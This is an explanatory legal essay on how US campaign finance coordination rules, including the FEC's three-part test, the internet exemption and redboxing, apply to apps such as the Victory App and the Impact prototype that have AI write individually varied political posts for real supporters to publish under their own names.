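# Legal tests of coordination applied to AI-orchestrated speech by real people

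## How do campaigns get real people to post messages written by AI?

The law often treats people who act together differently from people who do the same things separately. United States campaign finance law uses a coordination test to decide when an outside group's spending counts as a contribution to a candidate. Antitrust law uses one to distinguish a conspiracy from firms that merely behave alike, and social media companies have their own rules against networks of accounts used together to deceive people. These tests and rules all predate a kind of political campaign that came on the market in the mid-2020s, in which software writes a different message for each of many supporters and each supporter posts it under their own name from a genuine account.

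Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues named the practice "cyborg propaganda" in *Puppets or partners?* (2026). They define it as the "synchronized and semiautomated dissemination of algorithmically generated articulations of narratives" through a large number of verified human accounts, meaning that real people post text written by a machine. Other researchers had already used "cyborg" for single accounts that switch between human and automated behaviour. Under the newer definition, the people posting need not automate anything, because the automation is in the software that sends them their text.

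### The Victory App

The Israeli company LogiVote pitched one such product, the Victory App, to Canadian political professionals at a conference in Toronto in January 2026. Rory White reported the pitch in Canada's National Observer on 24 February, and The Catch's *How AI, Disinformation Distorts News and Politics* covers it more briefly.

Campaigns start by recruiting supporters, because AI can produce any number of comments but can't supply more voters with real accounts. They use the app to look for more supporters among the contacts of those they already have. Kunst and colleagues, drawing on White's reporting, describe campaigns that encourage users to report how their friends, relatives and neighbours lean politically. A campaign could then match this information with the public voter register.

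Next, the software scans social media for posts that attack the candidate. When it finds one, it alerts the supporters, whom the company wants to turn into "digital fighters", and offers each one a comment that AI has written for that person alone. The supporter pastes the comment under the hostile post and publishes it. The app automatically checks that the comment is up and gives the supporter 25 coins. Top scorers get a meeting with the candidate.

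The organiser is the person or body that decides what a campaign should say and launches it, here the candidate's team. A poster is a real person who publishes a supplied message from their own account. A directive is the organiser's instruction on what to say, where and when. A coordination app is the software that delivers the directive and the AI-written text.

How much of this happens outside sales presentations is less certain. The pitch is on record, and Kunst and colleagues report confirmed LogiVote clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. But LogiVote also sells call-centre software, fundraising tools and election-day dashboards, so those clients may not have used the AI comments. The claim of more than 2,000 successful campaigns comes from the company's own product description, which appears in Capterra's *LogiVote Software Pricing, Alternatives & More 2026* above a rating based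 on one user review. White and another Observer journalist also helped write *Puppets or partners?*, so the newspaper and the academic paper are not independent sources.

The same paper cites leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy as further evidence that such systems exist. The documents describe psychological profiling and mass-generated content, with campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. But as the paper summarises them, they do not show ordinary citizens lending their accounts, the practice that makes the legal question hard.

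LogiVote's founder, Yair Chen, sees no ethical problem, since users choose to take part. "What we are doing is actually real democracy," he told the Observer. There is a serious argument for his position, since users can refuse or rewrite the text. Kunst and colleagues set out the case for such apps before criticising them, and grant that a person who edits a draft is closer to a co-author than a relay. They add that some citizens hold firm opinions but lack the skill to put them persuasively, and that local activists may otherwise go unnoticed amid paid advertising. On this view, a coordination app helps people gain attention collectively, as a trade union helps workers gain higher wages.

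Critics reply that the poster's consent does not keep readers from being misled. Someone who sees forty differently worded defences of a candidate will assume that forty people each decided to speak up, and will not know that one organiser prompted them all. Kunst and colleagues object more to this hidden source than to the use of a machine to write the words. They also say that commercial apps hide from posters who is directing them. That seems not to apply well to the Victory App, where a supporter who collects coins in the hope of meeting the candidate can hardly doubt whose campaign it is. It may apply better when the organiser is an outside group with a bland name and undisclosed funders.

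### Bots, troll farms and form letters

In a cyborg campaign, the people who post are who their profiles say they are. Bot networks and troll farms, which are similar but older practices, use false identities that an investigator can find. A bot network has no real people behind its accounts. *Digital Yard Signs*, a 2024 study from Clemson University, documented one on X with at least 686 accounts, whose AI-driven personas had family pictures, Christian symbols and military imagery and gave opinions on American candidates. In a troll farm, human employees type the posts but pretend to be people who do not exist.

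Form letters and shared templates are more similar to AI-written posts, because real people send them under real names and an organisation supplies the words. But the words are the same each time, so a legislator's office that receives 900 identical emails knows it is dealing with a campaign. At the other extreme, volunteers write their own posts after a campaign asks for help. The request may be organised, but each post is evidence of what one person thinks and took the trouble to say. AI-written posts vary like the volunteers' posts but don't give the reader that evidence.

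This is why the practice also counts as astroturfing, the presentation of an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion. Astroturfing can be done with real people, and the earliest well-documented coordination app was designed to use them.

### Forerunners, and what AI changed

The Act.IL app assigned its users "missions", such as liking a comment, retweeting a message or reporting a video. Gilad Erdan, then Israel's minister of strategic affairs, announced it in New York in June 2017 as the centrepiece of a campaign against the movement to boycott Israel (Roth-Rowland, 2022, *Mission failed*). The app's founder told The Forward that companies had offered to build a botnet for the same tasks, but the founder turned them down, saying "We believe in real people" (*Shadowy Israeli App Turns American Jews Into Foot Soldiers In Online War*). An internal document praised a "no-logo" strategy,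 under which audiences would see content without judging it by who had made it. A researcher quoted by BuzzFeed News called the result "advanced digital political astroturfing".

Act.IL did not work very well. DFRLab, a research group that traces influence campaigns, watched the app during two days of fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2019 (*How a “Political Astroturfing” App Coordinates Pro-Israel Influence Operations*, 2019). Act.IL had about 17,500 registered accounts and emailed its users an urgent appeal, but the five tweets it promoted gained an average of 12 retweets each, equal to 0.07 percent of the user base. The app also relied on users to report honestly which missions they had completed, because linking it directly to the platforms might have broken their anti-spam rules. The Victory App addresses that weakness with an automatic check, and its ready-made comment reduces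 the effort that Act.IL still required of users whose mission was to write something.

In the United States, the comparable tool has been Greenfly, which political parties have used openly. WisDems, the Wisconsin Democratic Party, invited supporters to install the app, allow notifications and connect their Facebook, Instagram and Twitter accounts. Party staff would then send graphics, videos and "suggested captions" for supporters to share at the push of a button. Greenfly, the vendor, says Joe Biden's presidential campaign used the app to activate thousands of advocates, whose content led to tens of thousands of additional posts. Lawyers were evidently already thinking about coordination, since the Democratic National Committee's *Greenfly Terms* require each user to certify that they operate on the "coordinated side" of federal campaign finance law, or that a firewall separates them from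 any colleagues who do independent election spending.

Neither tool solved the problem of repetition. If an organiser writes one caption for a thousand supporters, they will all post the same text, and anyone can find the copies with a search. The clearest example is Words of Iron, a website that Israeli technology volunteers launched after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to supply ready-made replies for users to post. DFRLab's *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024) found that more than 600 accounts had posted one reply, word for word, over 1,400 times within two weeks. The supplied text also included the tool's own hashtag, which made the wider campaign traceable and appeared more than 40,000 times on X in five months. Some of the accounts were new or had been dormant for years, but many others appeared to belong to real users, including an Israeli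 deputy consul.

Organisers could always avoid such traces by having people rephrase the message, as China's paid government commentators did. That took labour, so campaigns had to choose between reach and concealment. A language model removes most of that labour. 404 Media's *AI-Powered Social Media Manipulation App Promises to 'Shape Reality'* described a prototype called Impact in October 2024. The organiser entered a few talking points and a target audience, and the software generated a "seed", a short instruction about style, for each supporter. One seed specified a calm, longer reply with historical context, another specified frustration, urgency and capital letters, and a third specified a very short, meme-style post with a trending hashtag. The model wrote a different draft of the same talking points for each seed, and each supporter received a notification addressed to them by name,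 with a text to copy.

In the demonstration, the presenter aimed these replies at an accurate post about an International Court of Justice opinion. He later told 404 Media that he had clicked on the top search result without looking at it. The software produces variations of any text it is given, whether or not the text is true.

Kunst and colleagues describe a more ambitious design, in which the model imitates the syntax and tone of a poster's earlier posts so that friends notice nothing odd. They cite conflicting research on whether current models can do this convincingly. Even the cruder method evades a search for duplicates, but it leaves other traces, such as the timing of the posts and the app's own records.

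It is not settled whether these campaigns change people's minds. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the influence of AI-assisted foreign campaigns on public opinion as an open question, and the Act.IL figures show that an app with many users may have few active ones. Most coordination rules, however, depend on the relationship between the parties and don't require proof of persuasion.

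### One example in four variants

We can compare those rules by applying them to one example. Suppose an app prompts 5,000 supporters to post, and AI writes a different post for each. The number comes from the opening scene of a paper by Kunst and colleagues, in which a campaign app sends 5,000 phones an instruction to post about a tax bill. Every poster is a real person who uses their own account and is free to edit the text or ignore the prompt. The posts don't show that they came from an app, and the posters need not know one another. Variants of the example differ in who runs the campaign, what it is about and whether the posters receive money.

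- Variant A: a candidate's own campaign committee runs the app, and the posters are unpaid.
- Variant B: an outside group runs it at the request of the candidate's staff. The posters are again unpaid.
- Variant C: the facts are those of variant B, except that each poster receives $50 a post.
- Variant D: a company runs the app against a bill in the legislature, and no post names a candidate.

The posts in variants A, B and C could look identical to a reader. Variant C costs the outside group $250,000 for one round if everyone takes part, while most of the cost of the unpaid variants is software and staff.

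Variant D closely resembles a real case. In September 2026 The Contrarian reported that an issue campaign in California, connected with the media company Paramount, had used an AI tool with members of the public. The organiser said that thousands of real Californians had taken part, but conceded that the reporter's own experience with the tool had "uncovered something that should not have happened". He promised safeguards to stop the tool from inventing or inferring personal details about participants, which suggests that a message sent under a real person's name can still contain false details about that person. The campaign then appears to have withdrawn the tool.

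A test of coordination can sort these variants only if it specifies which parties must be connected. In variant B, the candidate's staff have spoken to the outside group, and the group has sent directives to 5,000 posters, but the posters may never have communicated with the candidate or with each other. A rule about candidates and spenders applies to the relationship between the candidate's staff and the group, while a rule about conspiracies among equals would require some connection among the posters themselves.

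A test of coordination must also specify what conduct counts as coordinating. This could be a request, a payment, control over the wording, or perhaps just the use of the same software. Some bodies of law require an agreement, and it is far from obvious that a person who taps "copy" has agreed to anything with the other 4,999 people. Other rules don't require one. Meta's, for instance, depends on whether a group misleads others about who its members are or what they are doing.

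The legal consequence matters as much as the definition because it determines who is affected. If the outside group's spending counts as a contribution, the candidate may have accepted more than the law allows. The organiser bears any duty to disclose, and everyone who joined a conspiracy could be liable for it. When a platform finds a breach of its rules, it may close the account of a poster who sincerely believed the message.

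## When does US election law treat spending as coordinated with a candidate?

In variant B, an outside group pays for the app because the candidate's staff asked it to. Federal law may count that spending as a contribution to the candidate. If the group had acted alone, the government could not cap its spending, which would count as the group's own political speech. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), when it reviewed limits that Congress had passed after Watergate.

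Congress had capped both contributions, the money people give to candidates, and expenditures, the money they spend on their own political messages. The Court upheld the main limits on contributions and struck down most limits on expenditures. *Redboxing, Reverse Redboxing, and Buckley* (Bailey 2026) explains that the justices thought a contribution expresses support for a candidate, but a larger sum adds little to that message. A cap on expenditures directly reduces how much people can say and how many others they can reach.

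That left a way around the contribution limits, since a donor who had given the maximum could still pay the candidate's advertising bills. The Court called payments arranged with the candidate "disguised contributions" and allowed Congress to limit them like any other contribution.

Under the current statute, an expenditure counts as a contribution if someone makes it in "cooperation, consultation, or concert" with a candidate or the candidate's committee or agents, or at their "request or suggestion". An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, so a small amount of coordinated spending by an individual is lawful. Super PACs are committees that have been able to raise unlimited money since 2010 because they spend it independently. They may not contribute to candidates, so any spending they coordinate with a candidate is illegal. If the group in variant C were a super PAC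 and its $250,000 in payments to posters counted as coordinated, the whole sum would be illegal.

### How close must the two sides be?

The statute does not say how much contact between a campaign and a spender makes the spending coordinated. In *Federal Election Com'n v. Christian Coalition* (1999), a federal trial judge in the District of Columbia gave a fairly permissive answer. The Christian Coalition, a conservative religious organisation, had distributed voter guides comparing candidates' positions, including about 1.75 million in Virginia in 1994, when Oliver North was running for the Senate. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, argued that the Coalition had coordinated its spending with Republican campaigns.

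Much of the evidence concerned contacts between the Coalition and the campaigns. North's political director inferred from the campaign manager's remarks that the manager and the Coalition's Ralph Reed had discussed which issues the guides should cover, but the manager testified to not knowing that a guide was coming. In Arizona, one man sat on a House candidate's finance committee while chairing the Coalition's state branch. In both states, the Coalition hired the same telemarketing firm as the candidate.

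The judge, Joyce Green, held that this kind of spending on speech becomes coordinated if the candidate requests or suggests it. According to the FEC's summary of the case, it also becomes coordinated if the spender and the campaign have "substantial discussion or negotiation" about such things as the message's content, timing or audience, and emerge as "partners or joint venturers", even if not equal ones. Green found that the Coalition had not coordinated its guides with the candidates, according to a memorandum from the Brennan Center and two other reform groups, but she did not dismiss every charge.

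In the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, Congress ordered the FEC to write new coordination rules and forbade it to require "agreement or formal collaboration". The Supreme Court upheld that instruction in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003). It reasoned that money spent after a "wink or nod" can be as useful to a candidate as cash, so spending can be coordinated without an agreement. On this point, coordination is easier to establish under election law than under antitrust law, which requires an agreement.

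### The FEC's three-part test

The current test is in section 109.21 of the FEC's regulations, *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A message is a coordinated communication if it satisfies all three parts of the test, which lawyers call the payment, content and conduct prongs.

The payment prong requires that someone other than the candidate or party concerned pay for at least part of the message. Variant A does not meet this requirement because the candidate's committee is paying for its own app, and a campaign can't contribute to itself by spending its own money.

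The content prong limits the rule to messages with some connection to an election. A message can qualify in any of five ways:

- It is a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that names a federal candidate shortly before an election and reaches the relevant voters.
- It republishes the candidate's own campaign material.
- It expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat.
- It names a candidate or party and reaches the relevant voters close to an election. For House and Senate candidates the period is the last 90 days before a primary or general election. For presidential candidates it starts 120 days before a state's primary and runs until the general election.
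- No one could reasonably read it as anything other than an appeal to vote for or against a candidate.

All but the first of these apply only to a "public communication", which excludes unpaid online posts. Variant D would normally fail the content prong anyway, because its posts are about a bill and name no candidate.

The FEC gave its reasons for the original version of the rule in the Federal Register's *Coordinated and Independent Expenditures* (2003), where it described the content prong as a "filter". Messages that pass through it are not yet coordinated. The FEC must still look at how the payer dealt with the candidate, the candidate's committee or a party, and any one of five kinds of conduct is enough:

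1. The candidate's side requests or suggests the message, or the payer suggests it and the candidate's side assents.
2. The candidate's side is materially involved in decisions about the message, such as its content, audience, medium, timing or length.
3. The payer and the candidate's side have a substantial discussion, in which the payer learns something about the campaign's plans or needs that is material to the message.
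4. The payer hires a commercial vendor that has worked for the candidate in the previous 120 days, and the vendor uses or passes on material information from that work. The earlier work must be of a listed type, such as polling, choosing audiences or writing content.
5. Someone who worked for the candidate in the previous 120 days pays for the message, or that person's new employer does, and the person uses or passes on such information.

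The third, fourth and fifth standards also cover dealings with the candidate's opponent. When a group republishes campaign material, the first three standards cover only what the candidate did after preparing it, such as asking the group to distribute it.

In variant B, the candidate's staff asked the group to run the campaign. That meets the first standard, so there is no need to consider the others. Cases in which the group proposes the idea are harder. During the 2003 rulemaking, one commenter asked whether a candidate would be assenting "when a Congressman's eyes light up" at the mention of an advertisement. The FEC replied that assent can take many forms and depends on the facts, and that a candidate can always avoid the problem by rejecting the suggestion. It did not say whether changing the subject would count as assent.

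The fourth standard is the one that most nearly fits a coordination app. Suppose a campaign and an outside group buy the same app within 120 days, and the vendor helps both to choose audiences and write posts. Under this standard, the group's spending is coordinated only if the vendor also used or passed on what it learned from the campaign. A human consultant might do that by mentioning the campaign's plans to the group's staff, and a language model might do it by drawing on the campaign's private talking points when it drafts posts for the group. The rule refers to a vendor's owners, officers and employees, so it is unclear how the FEC would treat information that reached the group only through the software.

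Even if the FEC found coordination through the vendor, the candidate might not be held responsible. When the only relevant conduct falls under the fourth or fifth standard, the payer has made a contribution but the candidate has not accepted one.

Vendors can protect themselves with a firewall, which the Democratic National Committee's terms for Greenfly refer to. The vendor must stop information from flowing between the people who work for the candidate and those who work for the outside group, and must distribute a written policy to the staff and clients it affects. Former employees and political committees can use the same protection. The protection does not apply if specific information indicates that material facts about the campaign reached the payer anyway. Smaller exemptions cover a candidate's answers to questions about policy, endorsements of other candidates, and advertisements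 for a business that the candidate already owned.

All five standards concern the payer and the candidate's side, so the 5,000 posters in variant B have little bearing on them. The conduct prong does not depend on whether the posters know one another, edited their posts, or know who is running the app.

### Aligning in public

A group that wants to help a candidate without coordinating can read the candidate's website. The second to fifth standards do not apply if the material information came from a publicly available source. The first standard contains no such exception, but the FEC's 2003 explanation in the Federal Register distinguishes requests to the general public from requests to a "select audience". A campaign triggers the standard if it emails a request to a small group or makes it at an invitation-only dinner, but not if it posts the same request on a public web page. By that reasoning,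 a request sent through a private app would also count.

Campaigns routinely post their preferred messages and target audiences on a public web page, often inside a red box, where super PACs look for guidance. Political professionals call this redboxing. Kaveri Sharma described an early example in a 2021 Yale Law Journal article. In October 2018, Senator Jon Tester's campaign used its website to ask for an advertisement about certain votes his opponent had cast on veterans' issues. Five days later, two super PACs released a six-figure advertisement that cited each of those votes.

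The instructions can be precise. Bailey reproduces a 2022 redbox in which Jessica Cisneros, a House candidate in Texas, directed her message at liberals, voters under fifty and women in three counties. An abortion-rights super PAC posted a video with closely matching language 23 days later. Before the 2026 midterms, NOTUS reviewed campaign websites for *Democrats Embrace ‘Redboxing’ Loophole in Hot Congressional Races* and found more than a dozen Democratic candidates in close races using the technique, along with at least one Republican and both parties' committees. Five of the Democrats took their pages down after the reporter contacted them.

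A fuller count for 2022, published in the Election Law Journal, found that more than 200 federal candidates had redboxed, and that super PACs often spent hundreds of times more on their races than on those of candidates who had not. Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know that “Redboxing” Remains a Widespread Problem* presents these figures as evidence for reform. One of the study's two authors, Saurav Ghosh, works there. The comparison does not show that the red boxes attracted the money, because close races draw outside spending whatever the candidates put on their websites, and candidates in close races have the most reason to redbox.

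Still, redboxing gives anyone running a coordination app an easy way around the rule. Impact, the prototype that 404 Media described, needed a few talking points and a target audience, and a redbox supplies both. An outside group could copy them into the software and have 5,000 supporters post what the candidate wanted, without speaking to anyone on the campaign. Under the FEC's reading, that would turn variant B into independent spending.

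Ghosh, a former FEC enforcement lawyer, told NOTUS that the law contains no explicit exception for coordination over public platforms. This is a fair point about the request standard, because the exception appears only in the FEC's explanation and not in the rule. Sean Cooksey, a former Republican commissioner, dismissed the Campaign Legal Center's position as "pearl-clutching" and defended redboxing as free speech. Bailey also doubts the usual reform proposals, partly because they could restrict what candidates say in public and partly because campaigns keep finding new methods. In 2023, for instance, consultants for Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting Ron DeSantis for president, reversed the usual direction of redboxing by posting debate advice for him on their own public website.

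The FEC has done little to test any of these boundaries. No party may hold more than three of its six seats, and it needs four votes to penalise anyone. By its own account in 2019, it had not punished any illegal coordination since 2010, and Bailey cites a 2024 article that found no sign of a change. In the summer of 2026 it had too few members to take a binding vote. The statute allows private lawsuits in some circumstances when the FEC fails to act, so the rule could still be enforced against an organiser.

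### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* that the separate caps on political parties' spending in coordination with their candidates violate the First Amendment. In 2024, these caps ranged from $65,300 for most House candidates to about $32 million for a presidential candidate. The government had stopped defending the caps, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to do it.

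Twenty-five years earlier, the Court had upheld the same caps in *Colorado II*, accepting that donors might use a party to get round the limit on gifts to candidates, and that Congress could also act against donors' "undue influence" on politicians. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion overruled that decision. It said such limits can be justified only by preventing quid pro quo corruption, an exchange of "dollars for political favors", or the appearance of it. Kavanaugh wrote that influence, access and gratitude are not corruption, and that Congress may not restrict campaign spending to reduce the amount of money in politics or to give candidates a more equal chance.

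The majority accepted that the government may stop donors from evading the contribution limits, but thought it already had the means to do so. The limits remain, and under separate earmarking rules, money that a donor gives to a party and directs to a particular candidate counts as a contribution to that candidate. Parties and candidates must also disclose what they receive and spend. Kavanaugh added that most states let parties coordinate freely with their candidates for state office, and that no evidence of corruption through such coordination had emerged there.

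Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that a donor may give a candidate $7,000 across a primary and a general election, but can write one cheque for $551,300 to a joint fund that the candidate has set up with the national party and fifty state parties. The state parties can pass their shares to the national party, which can now use the money to pay the candidate's bills. The donor need not earmark anything. Kagan did not see how the earmarking rules would catch a candidate who promised a subsidy in return for a cheque to the fund. In the case itself, one campaign had made its own advertisement and sent the party the invoice, which the party said it would process.

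Kagan has the stronger argument about earmarking. The majority relied mainly on a passage in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) about a hypothetical donor who told the party committees where to send the money, but the donor in Kagan's example gives no such instruction. The two sides did not disagree about outside groups. The majority said in a footnote that its decision does not address the limits on those groups' coordinated spending, and added that parties have an especially strong interest in working with their own candidates. Kagan agreed that the holding in *Buckley* survives, but warned that anyone who follows the Court's recent decisions "might reasonably beware". Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) advise clients in *NRSC v. FEC*, a note from the law firm Skadden, that the restrictions on super PACs and non-profit advocacy groups remain in force.

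The legal status of Variants B and C therefore doesn't change, because an outside group is paying. If a national party paid instead, it could run the app at the candidate's request and spend without limit. It would have to report the spending, and it could accept no more than $44,300 a year from any one donor for its general account.

The Court's reasoning also makes it hard to use these limits against astroturfing. Coordination matters because a candidate may repay a valuable favour, and the value of that favour does not depend on whether voters know who arranged it. If a billionaire pays for a television advertisement at a candidate's request, the payment is a contribution even if the advertisement names the billionaire as its sponsor and misleads nobody. But spending by a group that runs the app without any contact with the candidate is independent, even if many readers wrongly believe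 that 5,000 people spoke up on their own.

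## Do AI-written posts by volunteers or paid posters fall under US election law?

In variant B, the outside group acts at the candidate's request, which satisfies the conduct part of the FEC's test. But its supporters post online, and nobody pays a platform to publish their posts. Since 2006 the FEC has left most such posts out of its coordination rules, under what lawyers call the internet exemption. The posts themselves are therefore easy to classify, but it is much less clear whether the exemption also covers what the organiser spends on software, staff and payments to posters.

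### What the internet exemption covers

The FEC can normally treat a message as coordinated only if it is a "public communication", as defined in section 100.26 of the agency's regulations. Newspaper advertisements and mass mailings qualify. An online message qualifies only if someone pays to place or promote it on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. A free post doesn't qualify even if the candidate helped to write it, and the campaign doesn't have to estimate its value or report it.

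Under sections 100.94 and 100.155, an individual who does unpaid political work online makes neither a contribution nor an expenditure, even when coordinating with a candidate. The exemption covers the person's time and equipment. In *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission*, Judge Cornelia Pillard (2024) gives the example of a person who has nothing to report after paying for WiFi at an internet café to write a blog post with a campaign's help.

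The organiser does not get the same protection. When the FEC adopted the exemption, it said that a political committee still makes an expenditure if it buys computers for people to campaign with online, or pays them a salary. It also said that an organisation makes an in-kind contribution (a gift of goods or services) if it gives its employees software and internet access specifically so they can influence a federal election online.

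Spending can become a contribution without meeting the FEC's three-part test for coordinated communications, because another regulation covers other kinds of coordinated spending. For example, if a group coordinates with a campaign to commission a poll for the candidate's use, the cost is ordinarily a contribution, even though a poll is not an advertisement. An organiser could therefore sponsor 5,000 exempt posts and still make an illegal contribution by paying for the work behind them.

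### Correct the Record

Correct the Record, a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, based its whole operation on the exemption. It announced that it would coordinate with Clinton's staff, and reasoned that the coordination rules did not apply because it would not buy advertising.

Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in October 2016 that the group had spent up to $5.95 million in coordination with the campaign, and that neither had reported the money as a contribution. Much of the work had little to do with the internet. A 30-person "war room" put out 18 news releases in one morning during Clinton's testimony to Congress about the Benghazi attack. A consultancy booked Clinton's allies on radio and television.

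The project most like a coordination app was Barrier Breakers, a "digital task force" on which the group planned to spend more than $1 million. It was to hire former reporters, bloggers, public affairs specialists and designers to "go after Clinton critics" online. These were paid staff, but they did the same work that the Victory App asks supporters to do in exchange for coins. It is unclear from the court's account whether the staff posted under their own names.

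The FEC's general counsel recommended finding reason to believe that Correct the Record and the campaign had broken the law, which would have opened an investigation. Only four commissioners were in office, and they split two to two along party lines, so the FEC closed the case in 2019. The two who blocked the investigation argued that the exemption extends to "input costs", meaning anything a group spends to produce an unpaid online message. They counted staff time, electricity, travel, consultants, graphic designers and actors. They also counted a poll that Correct the Record had commissioned during a primary debate, because the polling firm later put the results on its website free of charge. If a cost such as rent supported both online and offline work, they treated all of it as exempt.

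There is a reasonable case for a broad exemption. Publishing a post costs nothing, so exempting only publication would do little for anyone who needs a camera or a designer. The two commissioners also wanted a clear rule because they feared that people would say less online if they had to divide every overhead bill between exempt and regulated work. Lee Goodman, a former FEC chair, filed a brief supporting the agency when the dispute reached the appeals court. Even Campaign Legal Center apparently accepted that some input costs are exempt, such as the cost of producing a video that is then posted for free.

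In July 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless rejected the commissioners' version of the exemption. Pillard explained that it would let a committee exempt a staff member's salary because they spent some time blogging, or give a candidate a free poll by posting the results. The FEC cannot exempt coordinated costs that are "only tangentially related" to a later post. The court also found it arbitrary to dismiss the allegations about offline work for lack of evidence, since Correct the Record had told reporters it was coordinating with the campaign.

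But the judges left the FEC to decide which costs are close enough to a post to be exempt, and it has not done so. In October 2024, only two of the six commissioners then in office voted to find reason to believe that the group and the campaign had broken the law. The FEC dismissed the complaint again, by five votes to one. Four commissioners explained that both organisations had shut down, that records might be hard to obtain and that the time limit for enforcement had passed. They preferred to address input costs in a general rule, and the FEC told its lawyers to draft a proposal.

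Campaign Legal Center had meanwhile sued Correct the Record and the Clinton campaign directly. The statute allows such a suit only if the FEC fails to comply with a court's ruling within 30 days. In *Campaign Legal Center v. Federal Election Commission* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the FEC had complied, because it no longer relied on the reasoning that the appeals court had rejected and was free to reach the same result on other grounds. He blocked the private suit with evident reluctance, criticising the agency's "procedural gamesmanship".

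Campaign Legal Center appealed in February 2025. In its *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Motion to Hold Appeal in Abeyance* (2025), it asked the appeals court to wait for the outcome of *End Citizens United PAC v. FEC*. In that case, the full court is reconsidering whether judges can review the FEC's decisions not to prosecute when the agency says it is using its discretion. The FEC's *Court case alphabetical index* still listed both cases as active in June 2026.

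### When the poster is paid

The FEC's current definition of a public communication, in force since 2024, includes online messages "promoted for a fee". The fee must go to a website or platform. The FEC explained when it adopted the rule that the definition does not apply "where an individual is paid to create or share political content". The group in variant C could therefore pay 5,000 people $50 each to post without producing a public communication. If it then paid X to show one of the posts to more users, that post would become a public communication.

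Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asks the FEC to change this for influencers. Its examples show how common the practice has become. In 2022, John Fetterman's Senate campaign paid the reality television star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi for a video mocking his opponent that did not mention the payment. In 2024, Priorities USA, a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris, expected to pay influencers $5,000 to $15,000 per post and planned to let each one decide what to disclose about the payment. At those prices, the $250,000 that variant C costs would buy 16 to 50 posts.

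The FEC considered requiring disclaimers from paid bloggers in 2006 and decided against it. It reasoned that campaigns already reported what they paid, and that it would be unfair to ask more of bloggers than of other people campaigns pay. Campaign Legal Center replies that the reports seldom show who received the money. Campaigns usually hire an agency, which pays the influencers, so only the agency's name appears. Even if the group in variant C paid its posters directly, small payments could keep their names out of its reports. A committee has to itemise payments to a person only once they total more than $200, which would take five posts at $50 each.

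A rule based on the petition might still not cover variant C. Campaign Legal Center defines influencers as people who share content with "a significant number of subscribers or followers". Most of the 5,000 posters would be ordinary supporters with small followings, which is part of their value to the organiser because their friends have no reason to suspect an advertisement. A rule that required a notice on any paid post would cover them, but it would not cover unpaid posters.

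Some states have gone further than the FEC. Since 2024, California has required people to disclose in their posts when a campaign committee paid them to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure. The Texas Ethics Commission adopted a disclosure rule for paid posters in the same year. These rules apply to state and local elections, not federal ones. If variant C supported a candidate for governor of California, every post would need a notice, while posts in variants A and B would not, because their posters are volunteers.

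### Applying the rules to the four variants

Variant A raises no question of coordination, because the candidate's own committee is paying. The committee may tell 5,000 volunteers what to say, where and when, and supply every word. It must report what it spends on the app like any other expense. The volunteers' time is exempt, their posts are not public communications, and federal law does not require the posts to mention the campaign or the software.

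The result would be much the same if the campaign paid its posters. The $250,000 would be a campaign expense, which the law does not cap, and the posts would still need no disclaimer under the FEC's 2024 explanation. Readers could learn of the arrangement only from the campaign's financial reports, which might not show it if the money went through an agency.

In variant B, the volunteers and their posts are exempt for the same reasons. How to classify the outside group's spending on the app is unresolved, since the group acted at the request of the candidate's staff. After the appeals court's ruling, the classification may differ between the app's functions. Generating the text of a post resembles producing a video for free posting, which even Campaign Legal Center seems to regard as exempt. Searching supporters' contacts for likely voters is more like polling, because the results would be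 useful to the candidate even if nobody posted anything.

The cost of supplying the app is harder to classify. The FEC's 2006 remark about software comes close to describing it, but concerned an organisation's own employees, and these posters are volunteers. On the other hand, the app exists only to get people to post, so its cost is hardly tangential to the posts. No court has applied the exemption to a coordination app, and the exemption can defensibly be read either way. The group would be safest if it bought only the writing software and kept separate accounts for everything else.

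In Variant C, the group also pays the posters $250,000. The posters lose the personal exemption for any paid work, although their posts still fall outside the definition of a public communication. The group can argue that its payments are exempt input costs because a fee for posting is closely connected with the post. I think the statute's wording better supports the view that the payments are not exempt. The FEC has treated a committee's payments to online campaigners as expenditures since 2006, and expenditures made at a candidate's request are contributions.

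That reading is also untested. If it is right, a super PAC could not lawfully make any of the payments, and an individual donor would reach the $3,500 limit after 70 posts.

Variant D falls outside these rules because its spending is not "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election. The company could pay all 5,000 posters without reporting anything to the FEC, although lobbying law may impose other duties.

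### Three problems that AI adds

Some election rules apply only to large numbers of similar messages. A mailing is a "mass mailing", and therefore a public communication, if it includes more than 500 identical or "substantially similar" pieces within 30 days. The same threshold applies to telephone banks. A political committee must also include a disclaimer when it sends more than 500 substantially similar emails. Under the regulations, mailings or calls are substantially similar if they use substantially the same template or language and differ only in immaterial ways, such as the recipient's name, occupation or location.

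That definition suits a form letter with a blank for the name, but not software like Impact, which words the same talking points differently for each supporter. Suppose an outside group mails 5,000 AI-written letters to voters at a candidate's request. If similarity depends on wording, it may be that no two letters are similar, and the group could argue that it has not sent a mass mailing even though it has sent ten times the threshold. If similarity depends on the message, the letters clearly qualify. The definition's reference to a template or language favours the group, but the threshold is meant to separate mass campaigns from private correspondence, which favours the FEC. The question is untested. It doesn't affect social media posts, which are exempt however similar they are.

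When a candidate and an outside group use the same AI vendor, the common-vendor standard would not apply to unpaid posts, because it is part of the test for coordinated communications. It would become relevant if the group used the app's text in paid advertisements.

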